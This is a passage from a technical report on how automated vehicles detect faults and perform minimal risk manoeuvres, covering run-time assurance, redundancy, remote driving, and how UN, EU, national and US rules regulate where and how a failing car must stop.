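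A car can also leave its ODD without detecting it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that the car may then keep driving normally. The problem appears only when something fails and the car has to perform an MRM that was not designed for those conditions.

Safety methods are still weakest at handling unforeseen events. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, methods for physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar scenes rely heavily on testing. Tests can include only the unfamiliar scenes that someone has thought of or recorded.

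### Carrying on, slowing down or stopping

Once a monitor reports a fault, the car can carry on as normal, switch to degraded operation, ask a person to take over or stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* summarises two ideas for degraded operation. Colwell and colleagues proposed a *restricted operational domain*, the part of the ODD that a car can still handle with the equipment that still works. For the motorway car, this might mean speeds below 26.3 m/s, dry weather and no overtaking. Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing an ODD into many small "µ-ODDs", such as driving at 50 km/h on a dry road or driving on ice. Designers could combine the two ideas by listing which µ-ODDs the car can still handle after each fault.

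Slow driving is sometimes accepted as a lasting fallback state. In a 2019 white paper by 11 companies, including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, a motorway system that has lost some of its capabilities may slow to 80 km/h and keep driving. The companies call this a minimal risk condition, although SAE reserves that term for a stopped vehicle.

A monitor that is too sensitive is itself dangerous. Suppose it takes ten readings a second and one in a thousand is wrong. A car that reacted to every bad reading would have a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Waiting for three in a row would reduce that to one in about 28,000 hours, provided the errors were independent. It would also delay the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 6 metres.

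Sensor errors are often linked, since spray from one lorry can spoil every reading for several seconds. If spray caused a false alarm every 50 hours and real faults occurred every 5,000 hours, 99% of stops would be unnecessary. This is a good reason for the car to slow down on weak evidence but require stronger evidence before stopping. Slowing from 30 to 26 m/s does little harm even when there is no fault, whereas an unnecessary stop leaves people beside fast traffic.

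The car also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode can keep it from switching rapidly back and forth, and so can a minimum waiting time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use such a "dwell time" for a delivery robot with two controllers. The robot switches to its trusted controller immediately when necessary. It switches back only after the dwell time has passed, and only if the other controller's next command would keep it in a safe state. Without the delay, rapid switching could make the robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

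### When there is a driver to ask

The motorway car has no driver, but a Level 3 car can issue a transition demand, which asks its driver to take over. Karakaya's (2024) dissertation, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, cites a meta-analysis of 129 studies in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, with times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car covers 82 metres in the average time and almost 600 metres in the longest, so the ADS has to keep driving while it waits. Drivers took longer when they had a handheld device or had never experienced a take-over.

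Karakaya's own experiments examined what people do when the car announces an MRM that it can complete without them.

| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Video survey | 49 | With the car in the right-hand lane, about 12% preferred a stop in the lane and 37% a stop on the shoulder |
| Simulator, with driver input allowed or blocked | 56 | About 64% intervened in at least one of two manoeuvres |
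| Simulator, with or without advice on the windscreen | 36 | About 73% intervened in at least one of two manoeuvres |
| Simulator, driving near a car that performs an MRM | 35 | Drivers coped best when the car stopped on the shoulder and worst when it stopped in its lane |

Most people who intervened wanted to overtake the obstacle on the left. In the first simulator study, they first intervened about 6 seconds after the announcement, and four of them collided with traffic approaching from behind. In the second, they first intervened after about 4 seconds. When the middle lane was occupied in that study, advice reduced the share of drivers who still tried to use it from 70% to 21%.

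Drivers whose input was blocked had more collisions and other dangerous events than drivers with full control, probably because the experiment blocked only the pedals. Drivers could still force the steering wheel against the motor, and they moved into the next lane without being able to brake or accelerate.

Karakaya recommends giving the driver about 5 seconds to take over if the lane to the left is free. If that lane is occupied, the car should block the pedals and steering wheel completely, where possible, and carry out the MRM. The experiments support this only for an MRM that works. Karakaya did not test one that malfunctioned, and a locked-out driver could not correct a car that was steering towards a person on the shoulder.

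Knowing that the car can stop by itself may also make drivers less prepared. In a 2022 study by Ichinose and colleagues, which Karakaya discusses, 3 of 14 drivers who had been told about an MRM function crashed while taking over, compared with 1 of 14 who had not been told. The groups are too small to show that the information caused the difference. Karakaya's participants were mostly young, held German licences and drove in simulated sunshine and light traffic, so real interventions could go worse on a wet, crowded motorway.

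### A simple controller behind a complex one

The software that normally drives the car may be too complex to verify, and it may be the part that has failed. *Run-time assurance* therefore checks the software while it operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that testing and verification before release cannot guarantee that a learned system will behave only as its engineers anticipated.

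The best-known design is Simplex. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple trusted controller serves as backup, and a monitor switches control between them. The monitor must switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover.

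Suppose the motorway car is travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary obstacle 130 metres ahead, and its trusted controller needs 127.5 metres to stop. The complex controller proposes to hold the speed for the next tenth of a second, which would leave only 127 metres. The monitor therefore rejects the command and switches to the trusted controller immediately. If it waited until the complex controller had clearly made a mistake, the trusted controller would take over too late to stop the car before the obstacle.

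Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex on a robot that drives at up to 1 m/s and must stay within 1 metre of its path. In simulation, Simplex kept the robot safe and performed about as well as standard controllers, and preliminary field tests supported this result. A slow robot can almost always stop, so these tests are only weak evidence that Simplex would work as well in a car on a motorway.

In an earlier version for obstacle detection, the trusted layer could respond only with a full stop. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues consider this too conservative. In their design, the trusted layer first sends the complex planner the limit it has broken and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and otherwise carries out the trusted layer's own safe action. The proof is short because the car carries out only plans that have passed the check or actions already known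 to be safe. For the motorway car, the first response could be "stay below 26.3 m/s" instead of an immediate stop in the lane.

The design also lets the trusted layer use lane markings found by machine learning, which safety standards normally prohibit. The researchers argue that this can be safe if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. But in their illustration both use the same sensors, so a dirty lens could impair both. Designers also need to check for shared inputs.

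### Keeping a stopping trajectory ready

A trusted controller needs a path to follow, but the car may be unable to plan one after a fault. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* gives the basic rule that the car drives on only if a safe fallback will exist at the next step, and otherwise carries out the previous fallback. An earlier paper, *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), explains how the choice of fallback affects normal driving. A gentle stop is more comfortable but needs more clear road. At 30 m/s, the car needs 240 metres to stop when braking at 2 m/s² and 127.5 metres at 4 m/s². Always keeping the gentle stop available would force it to slow down far more often.

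Two designs ensure that the car has a fallback trajectory before it starts a manoeuvre. In *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a supervisor checks both the driving trajectory and the emergency trajectory at every step. If either fails, the car follows the last emergency trajectory that passed. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every behaviour module, such as one for changing lanes, to supply its own fail-safe trajectory along with its plan.

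Sometimes the planner takes too long even though nothing is broken. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) offers three substitutes for the unfinished plan: the latest safe intermediate result, the unused part of the previous plan, or a separately calculated trajectory that stops the car.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) tested the approach in critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. Even with a planner that was unaware of other road users, the car executed only safe trajectories. This shows that the safety layer can work without a good planner, but it still needs good data. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* says that something else must ensure that the supervisor's input is correct. If the motorway car's radar had been failing unnoticed for a minute, every trajectory stored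 during that minute could be wrong.

A stored trajectory also lets the car stop after it loses all perception. The car can follow the path by measuring its wheel speeds and rotation, but errors build up. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, and a constant heading error of half a degree would put it 1.1 metres off course after 127.5 metres. The stop is therefore much safer from a low speed. The car should start it at once, while its stored traffic data is still recent.

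### What remains possible after a failure

How much backup equipment a car needs depends on what it must do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, point out that continuing to drive can require different hardware from making a single stop. In their model, each layer of equipment, such as sensing, computing or power, gets a score between 0 and 1. The lowest score among the layers a task needs sets the limit for that task, so a car whose brakes score 0.2 is limited to 0.2 when it needs to brake, even if its sensors are perfect.

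They also check each direction separately. The motorway car could have good sensing overall but none on the side facing the shoulder, in which case it could safely follow its lane but not pull onto the shoulder.

The next table shows what the motorway car could still do after a single failure if it had the backup listed. The entries are inferences from what each manoeuvre requires, not test results.

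| Failure | Backup | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the forward sensing | Remaining sensors | Slow down and reach the shoulder |
| All perception | Stored trajectory and motion sensors | Stop along the stored path, usually in the lane |
| Main computer | Second computer | Stop in the lane, or on the shoulder if the second computer can process sensor data |
| Main brakes | Second brake system, perhaps weaker | Make a longer stop, often on the shoulder |
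| Steering motor | Second steering motor | Reach the shoulder; without the second motor, only brake straight ahead |
| Main power supply | Backup battery | Reach any stopping place within the battery's range |
| Link to the remote operator | The ADS itself | Drive to a stopping place without help |

After most of these failures, the car is relying on its last backup. A second brake fault would leave it unable to stop under control. For the same reason, the failure of an unused backup should trigger a response, even though the car still drives normally. Kröger and Brettin give the loss of the reserve power supply as an example and note that regulations and standards do not specify how to handle it.

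A backup is of little use if one event disables both it and the main system. Suppose the ADS and its fallback each fail once in 10,000 hours (an invented rate). If the failures are independent, both occur in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of ADS failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, the car loses both about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Making the fallback ten times more reliable would barely change that rate, while removing the shared cause would bring it back to about once in 100 million hours.

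Shared causes of failure include a common power cable, a flooded compartment, a faulty software update and bad weather. Identical copies of a program are especially vulnerable. If a neural network fails to recognise an overturned trailer, an exact copy running on a second computer will fail in the same way. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues therefore favour backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

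Even different sensors can degrade together. Ferreira and Fallahi combine two overlapping sensors with scores q₁ and q₂ as

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

Two sensors that each score 0.7 have a combined score of 0.91. If fog cuts both to 0.3, the combined score falls to 0.51, well below the 0.7 that either sensor scores alone in clear weather. The researchers warn that the formula does not give a probability and that engineers must model common causes separately. They tried the method only on an invented vehicle. Removing parts rarely left an acceptable design, while moving or merging functions worked more often and cut lifetime cost by up to 5.55%.

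Engineers disagree about whether the fallback should be separate from the ADS. ISO's standard treats the MRM as a function within the ADS, while *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes a dedicated system. If fog is approaching and the ADS still works, it has the best sensors and software for finding the shoulder. If the ADS has failed, a function inside it may be unavailable, and a separate system is needed. A car can have both and switch to the separate system when the ADS fails, as long as the two do not share a power supply or a design error.

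### When a remote driver loses the connection

Some cars have no ADS, and a person drives them remotely over a mobile network. When the connection fails, a common fallback is to brake to a standstill immediately. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated what happens to the driver behind. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight urban road, made the front car brake, and varied the following driver's reaction time. They used two different models of how people brake and limited the following car's braking to 3.41 m/s².

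| Reaction time | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These are not crash rates for real traffic. Many scenes come from successive moments of the same two cars, the simulation leaves out how often connections fail, and drivers in an emergency may brake harder than the model allows. But the collision rate was still about 10% when both cars braked at 6.5 m/s² and the driver reacted after 1 second. The results are enough to reject the assumption that an immediate stop is harmless at city speeds.

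When a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes, the driver behind has no warning, because the lost connection can't be seen from outside. Braking more gently helps that driver, but the car then travels further with nobody watching the road. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", a stretch ahead that the remote driver must always keep clear so that the car can stop within it. This reduces the danger in front, although a pedestrian can still step into the corridor, and it doesn't reduce the danger from traffic behind.

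Ordinary driver assistance also cannot take over when a lost connection leaves no one to supervise it. Brettin and colleagues explain that automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm from imminent collisions, while lane-keeping and similar functions need a person to supervise them.

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) criticises the general assumption that less motion means less risk, which holds only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* does not count a blind stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre, because a car that has not analysed its surroundings cannot compare its options. By this reasoning, the term fits a stored trajectory better, because the car checked that trajectory against the surrounding traffic moments earlier.

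An onboard ADS may not be able to take over when a remote driver loses the connection. Suppose a driverless car reaches roadworks that its ADS cannot handle, and a remote driver starts steering it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car has to rely on that same ADS. The paper proposes allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can perform an MRM without the connection. A dropped connection would then be an inconvenience with a planned response, and engineers would no longer have to prove that a mobile network never fails.

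The main drawback is that before companies could use remote drivers in places an ADS cannot handle, someone would have to build a stopping system that works there. Such a system is easier to build than an ADS that can drive through those places, especially at low speed. At 5 m/s, a car with a half-second reaction time and 4 m/s² braking stops in less than 6 metres, so its stopping system would need to check only a short stretch of the roadworks ahead.

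## What road vehicle law requires of a fallback

Much like the engineers' own requirements, vehicle regulations set out a circumstance, a response and sometimes a limit, and leave the rest to the maker. How much they leave open varies widely. One UN regulation limits how hard an approaching driver may have to brake when a failing car changes lanes, while a newer one does not prescribe where the car should end up.

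Enforcement also varies. Under the EU's type approval system, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. Countries that have joined a 1958 UN agreement can recognise each other's approvals. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles.

### Regulation 157: when the driver does not respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems. These drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The first version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. A driver must remain available, so these are Level 3 systems.

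Most problems lead first to a transition demand. The "minimum risk manoeuvre", as this regulation calls it, comes second.

| Circumstance | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the car's motorway exit | Transition demand | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather | Transition demand | On detection |
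| A failure that stops the system meeting the regulation | Transition demand | Immediately |
| The driver leaves the seat | Transition demand | After more than one second |
| The driver seems unavailable | Warning, then transition demand | At the latest after 15 seconds of warning |
| The driver ignores a transition demand | Minimum risk manoeuvre | No earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began |
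| A severe failure of the system or vehicle | The manoeuvre may begin at once | None |

Under the first row, a car travelling at 130 km/h must begin the demand about 525 metres before the exit. It covers 361 metres during the ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s².

Ten seconds is well above the average take-over time in the meta-analysis that Karakaya cites, though not above the longest. But the sentence that requires this wait sets only a minimum, so a system that waited ten minutes would satisfy it. Other provisions, such as the general ban on unreasonable risk, have to rule out such a long wait.

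Once the manoeuvre begins, the car must come to a standstill unless the driver takes over. It must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a very short time, for instance to jolt the driver to attention, or after a severe failure. The hazard lights come on at the start, switch off while the car indicates for a lane change, and then come back on.

### Changing lanes during the manoeuvre

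A car that can only stop in its own lane may not use the system above 60 km/h. For use at higher speeds, the car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which requires sensors that cover the front, sides and rear.

The car may change lanes during a fallback manoeuvre only if doing so minimises the risk and no failure limits its ability to do so safely. It must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes. It may change lanes sooner if it would otherwise miss its stopping place, or if the lane change is no more critical than an ordinary one.

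The rule for traffic approaching in the target lane is unusually exact. Let v be the car's own speed and Δv the extra speed of the vehicle behind. The gap has to be at least

Δv·B + Δv²/(2A) + v·C

where A is the hardest braking that the car should impose on the other driver, B is the delay before that driver brakes, and C is the time gap that must remain. In an ordinary lane change, A is 3.0 m/s² and C is 1 second. During the fallback, A rises to 3.7 m/s², and C drops to half a second if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. B is 0.4 seconds if the car has been moving sideways in full view of the other vehicle for at least a second.

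Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a vehicle is approaching from behind in the slower lane at 30 m/s. An ordinary lane change needs a gap of about 41 metres, but one made during a fallback needs only about 28. The regulation lets a failing car impose more on other drivers so that it can get out of traffic.

If the rear sensors detect no vehicle, the car must assume that one is approaching just beyond their range. In a traffic lane, the assumed vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to 160 km/h. On the hard shoulder, its speed is the lower of 80 km/h and 40 km/h above the car's own speed. The lower assumed speed makes the shoulder easier to enter, which seems sensible, although an ambulance passing a queue on the shoulder could be going faster.

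### "Target stop area"

The car must stop in a "target stop area". The definition gives as examples an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, ground beside the road, the slowest traffic lane and the car's own lane. Of these, the car must choose the one that offers the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

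The given circumstances include failures of the system itself. Suppose a Level 3 car loses part of its forward sensing, as the driverless car in the motorway example did. One failed sensor does not count as a severe failure unless something else also affects safe operation. The car therefore issues a transition demand and keeps driving for at least ten seconds, slowing down if necessary. If the driver does not respond and the remaining sensors cannot support a lane change, the car complies with the regulation by stopping in its lane. A car with better backup sensors would have to pull onto the shoulder.

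This is the attainable condition that Bryant Walker Smith described for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), where a weaker system faces a lower standard. The 60 km/h rule partly corrects for this by requiring makers of faster systems to provide the ability to leave the lane, but it does not require them to preserve that ability after a sensor fault.

### The 2026 UN regulation

Regulation 157 does not cover cars without a driver. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted a much broader regulation for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, on both motorways and city streets.

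The regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the legal procedure takes longer. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, at the end of January 2027. Until then it is a draft with the provisional number 185. Countries that object, or that give notice that they will not apply it yet, will not be bound when it takes effect.

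A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. Each member decides through its own procedures whether to put the text into national law.

Both texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". The older wording lasted a long time in places. For example, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises a late proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, since "mitigated" implies only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise be.

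The regulation distinguishes features that rely on a "fallback user", who takes over on request, from features that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a vehicle with a feature that relies on a fallback user must go to a mitigated risk condition if no such user is available or the user fails to respond. A driverless vehicle has no fallback user, so it must reach that condition by itself.

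How much the two kinds of fallback should differ is unsettled. In April 2026, SAE objected to a passage in the draft guidance that implied a lower standard for features without a fallback user. Under SAE's replacement text, both kinds of fallback would aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after the vehicle leaves its ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A few days later, another proposal recommended deleting an explanation of how the two fallbacks differ because the working group had not fully explored the matter. That proposal leaves the question to the next phase of work, according to its GlobalAutoRegs summary.

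The drafters deliberately wrote the performance requirements to specify when a vehicle needs a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The proposed guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists the lane, the shoulder, a motorway exit and the nearest parking spot as possible places. It gives no order of preference, although these options range from second-worst to best in most rankings.

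### A stop in a bad place need not appear in the reports

The regulation requires makers to report certain events after vehicles go into service, including an ADS's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that makers do not have to report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe location, a term the regulation does not define. They also do not have to report conflicts with other road users on the way there.

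Suppose a driverless car stops just beyond a blind bend and three drivers swerve around it. The car has reached a mitigated risk condition, so the stop is not reportable as a failure to reach one. If someone had hit the car, the separate duty to report serious events could apply. Regulators would therefore learn about bad stopping places mainly from collisions, which are much rarer than near misses.

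The guidance may eventually narrow this gap, but it is on a later schedule than the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that WP.29 was due to discuss the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. If nobody blocks the regulation, authorities will be able to apply it for several weeks without agreed guidance. The working group also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

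### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

The EU's own rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), cover fully automated vehicles in three uses: within a predefined area, on a predefined route between two hubs, and in automated parking. A driverless car on a motorway would be covered only if it ran on such a route or in such an area.

The vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents the automated driving system from performing the driving task. After a collision, it must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. Passengers must also be able to request the manoeuvre.

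The vehicle must respond by coming to a full standstill "in the safest possible place", taking traffic and the road into account. As in Regulation 157, it aims to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. It must also signal its intention to passengers and other road users, for instance with hazard lights. If the fault affects the steering or brakes, the manoeuvre must allow for what still works.

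For a lesser fault, the regulation requires only that the ADS "respond safely", so the maker has to decide which faults are lesser and which prevent the driving task. If a fault cuts the motorway car's sensing range to 100 metres, the car can't drive safely at 30 m/s but can at 26 m/s. The regulation allows temporary restrictions such as a lower top speed, so one maker could argue that the car should slow down and continue, while another could treat the same fault as preventing the driving task and stop the car.

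The regulation is clearer about whose safety counts. In critical situations, the ADS may not prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside. A selection method that scores only the occupants' risk, like the one in the Ford patent, would be hard to defend under this rule.

The vehicle must also record each time it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre or reaches a minimal risk condition, with the reason, the time and its GPS position. An authority with access to these records could check where vehicles stopped without waiting for a manufacturer to decide that a stop had gone wrong.

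### The parking amendment

In March 2026, the EU added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to go directly to a minimal risk condition if the system recognises misuse or damage.

At 30 km/h, a car with a half-second reaction time and 4 m/s² braking stops in about 13 metres. Other vehicles in a car park are usually slow too, so an immediate stop is a reasonable default there, though it would be a poor one on a motorway.

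The amendment also lets a car continue its trip at once if a positioning error makes it appear to leave its ODD and the system then confirms that it is still inside. This avoids an unnecessary stop, but the amendment sets no limit on how long the confirmation may take.

In four failure tests, the tester cuts the wireless link, disconnects a sensor, creates a fault in the car park's equipment, or disables a relevant part of the vehicle. In a separate test, the tester covers a sensor. The car must manage the failure "safely" or react "appropriately". The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same test.

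The EU's exemptions previously covered at most 1,500 registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle per year. The amendment makes unlimited production possible for valet parking, but not for the other two uses.

### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

Kröger and Brettin report that German and Swiss rules are based on or consistent with the EU requirements. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless operation in approved areas. The act defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.

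Unlike the EU text, the Act also requires a driverless vehicle to enter the minimal risk condition by itself if its radio link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it. This protects against a vehicle driving on when nobody can supervise it, but a vehicle whose ADS still works perfectly may have to pull over because of poor coverage. A German operator therefore has good reason to check a route for dead spots as well as for stopping places.

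Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, in effect since March 2025, permits driverless vehicles only on routes the authorities have approved, with an operator monitoring the vehicles. Approving each route lets the authorities check for stretches with nowhere acceptable to stop, which they could not do if they approved only the vehicle.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Officials use these principles to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely enough to be authorised. The Act itself does not list stopping places or set a braking limit. If a vehicle relies on a person to take over, it must be able to respond safely if that person does not take over in time. If a vehicle does not rely on a person to take over,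 a licensed operator is responsible for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them.

In 2025 the government planned to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. What it requires of a fallback will depend largely on the safety principles and the regulations under the Act. "Careful and competent" is a demanding standard for a stop, since a careful driver with a working car would rarely choose to park in a motorway lane. But the standard is harder to apply to a car whose sensors have failed, because human drivers have no equivalent fault.

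### The United States and China

The United States has no federal rule on how an ADS must perform a fallback. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act against defects once vehicles are on the road, and it requires reports of certain crashes.

Support for the UN text does not change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process after the vote, but can give written notice if it finds it cannot adopt the text. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (March 2026), the law firm Sidley wrote that the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The article also describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 that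 aims to replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

Until such a law passes, state laws set some requirements. Arizona, for example, allows a vehicle to operate without a human driver only if it will achieve a minimal risk condition after a failure that leaves the ADS unable to perform its driving task. The law makes clear when this requirement applies, but not where the vehicle must stop, how soon, or how hard it may brake, so a car that always stops in its lane can meet it.

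In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country's mandatory national standard was based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer that sells in several markets may therefore have to meet specific requirements in China on points it could settle in its own safety case elsewhere. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

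### The rules side by side

| Rules | Main triggers | Where the vehicle must stop | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | No response from the driver; severe failure | The achievable place with the lowest risk, which can be its own lane | In force |
| UN Regulation 185 (draft) | No fallback user available or responding; other cases in which the ADS must stop | No prescribed place | Objection period ends in January 2027 |
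| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Largely the same | No prescribed place | Adopted; needs national action |
| EU 2022/1426 | ODD boundary, disabling failure, collision, passenger request | "Safest possible place" | In force, with parking rules added in March 2026 |
| Germany | As in the EU, plus loss of the radio link | Safest possible place | In force |
| Switzerland | Consistent with the EU | Consistent with the EU, on approved routes | In force since March 2025 |
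| Britain | No response from the user; other cases depend on the authorisation | No place named in the Act | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| US federal rules | None specific to a fallback | None | Bill introduced in February 2026 |
| Arizona | Failure that disables the ADS | Any minimal risk condition | In force |
| China | Based on the draft global regulation | More detailed national provisions | Separate national standard |

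None of the rules in force in this table requires a car to reach the hard shoulder whenever one is available. The most precise figures, in Regulation 157, govern the manoeuvre rather than where it ends.

### Should the law name the stopping place?

The main reason for leaving the end state open is that the right place to stop depends on the fault, the road and the traffic. A car that cannot steer, for example, could not obey a rule that always required stopping on the shoulder. Under the draft UN guidance, the process is likewise expected to vary with the situation and the system's capabilities.

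Under one fairly rigid instruction in the UN rules, a vehicle that has been in a collision may have to stay where it is unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objects that this seems to assume an agent will arrive quickly. Where help is slow, a driverless car with a dented bumper could block a lane for a long time.

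If the law does not prescribe a stopping place, however, somebody has to judge each maker's choice. The 2026 UN regulation relies mainly on the safety case for this, together with audits and monitoring in service. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, supports safety cases but warns that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in a country where makers certify themselves, so it wants independent experts or the regulator to assess them. It also wants makers to disclose how many miles their systems drive, and crash reports to record whether the ADS had begun a fallback. Its list of minimum details for those reports does not include whether the stopping place was safe, so the gap that SAE identified would remain.

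The industry objects to the same openness for a different reason. The Alliance supports the global regulation, but argues that US standards must be objective and measurable, and that "a competent and careful human driver" is neither. It also wants makers to be free to choose how they meet a requirement. These two aims conflict for fallbacks. A requirement to "stop on the hard shoulder" is easy to test but takes away the maker's choice of where to stop. Changing it to "stop in the safest possible place" would restore that choice, but testers would have nothing to measure.

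A conditional rule could reconcile them in the most common cases. An example is "If the vehicle can still steer and brake, and its sensors confirm a free stretch of shoulder within the next 500 metres, it shall stop there." The 500-metre figure is invented. A tester could check the rule on a track by disabling one sensor at a time. The safety case would still cover tunnels, failed steering and any other situation that doesn't meet the condition.

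A maker could avoid this rule by fitting sensors so poor that they never confirm a free shoulder. So the law would also need to set a minimum capability after each common fault, such as finding a shoulder with any one sensor disabled. This would turn Smith's expected condition into a testable requirement, but every car would need more backup equipment. Regulators would have to develop much of the test themselves, because ISO's procedure for shoulder stops is still unfinished. They could start with the GPS positions that EU vehicles already have to record, which would show how often cars stop in a lane beside a usable shoulder.

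## Ending the stop: recovery, restart and remote help

Once the motorway car has stopped on the hard shoulder, someone has to make sure that approaching drivers can see it, look after the passengers and find out what went wrong. The car can then stay where it is, drive on, move to a better place at reduced speed or wait for a tow. The longer it stands there, the greater the risk. In their analysis of privately owned cars, Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards describe how to reach a standstill but mostly don't specify what should happen next.

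### Warning other traffic: the driverless lorry

An ADS can switch on hazard lights by itself, but a driverless lorry has nobody aboard to put out the warning devices that US rules also require. Within ten minutes of stopping, a lorry's driver must place three reflective triangles or at least six burning flares at set positions in front of and behind it.

Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, asked to use flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US lorries, refused the request in December 2024 after receiving 51 public comments, of which 25 were broadly in favour, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral.

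FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024) describes the evidence from two 2022 studies. In the first, sponsored by Waymo, 48 people drove past a stopped lorry on a test track. After a curve in daylight, 9 out of 12 noticed the lorry with beacons and 12 out of 12 noticed it with triangles. FMCSA called the beacon result significantly worse, but the samples were very small. If both devices worked equally well, all three misses would occur in the beacon group by chance about one time in nine.

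In the second study, Aurora parked a lorry beside a Texas motorway and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Slightly more drivers responded to the beacons overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in total.

The most serious objection to both studies is that neither measured how drivers react to a stopped lorry with no warning device. Many drivers would slow down or move over for a large lorry anyway, so similar reactions to beacons and triangles do not show that either device works.

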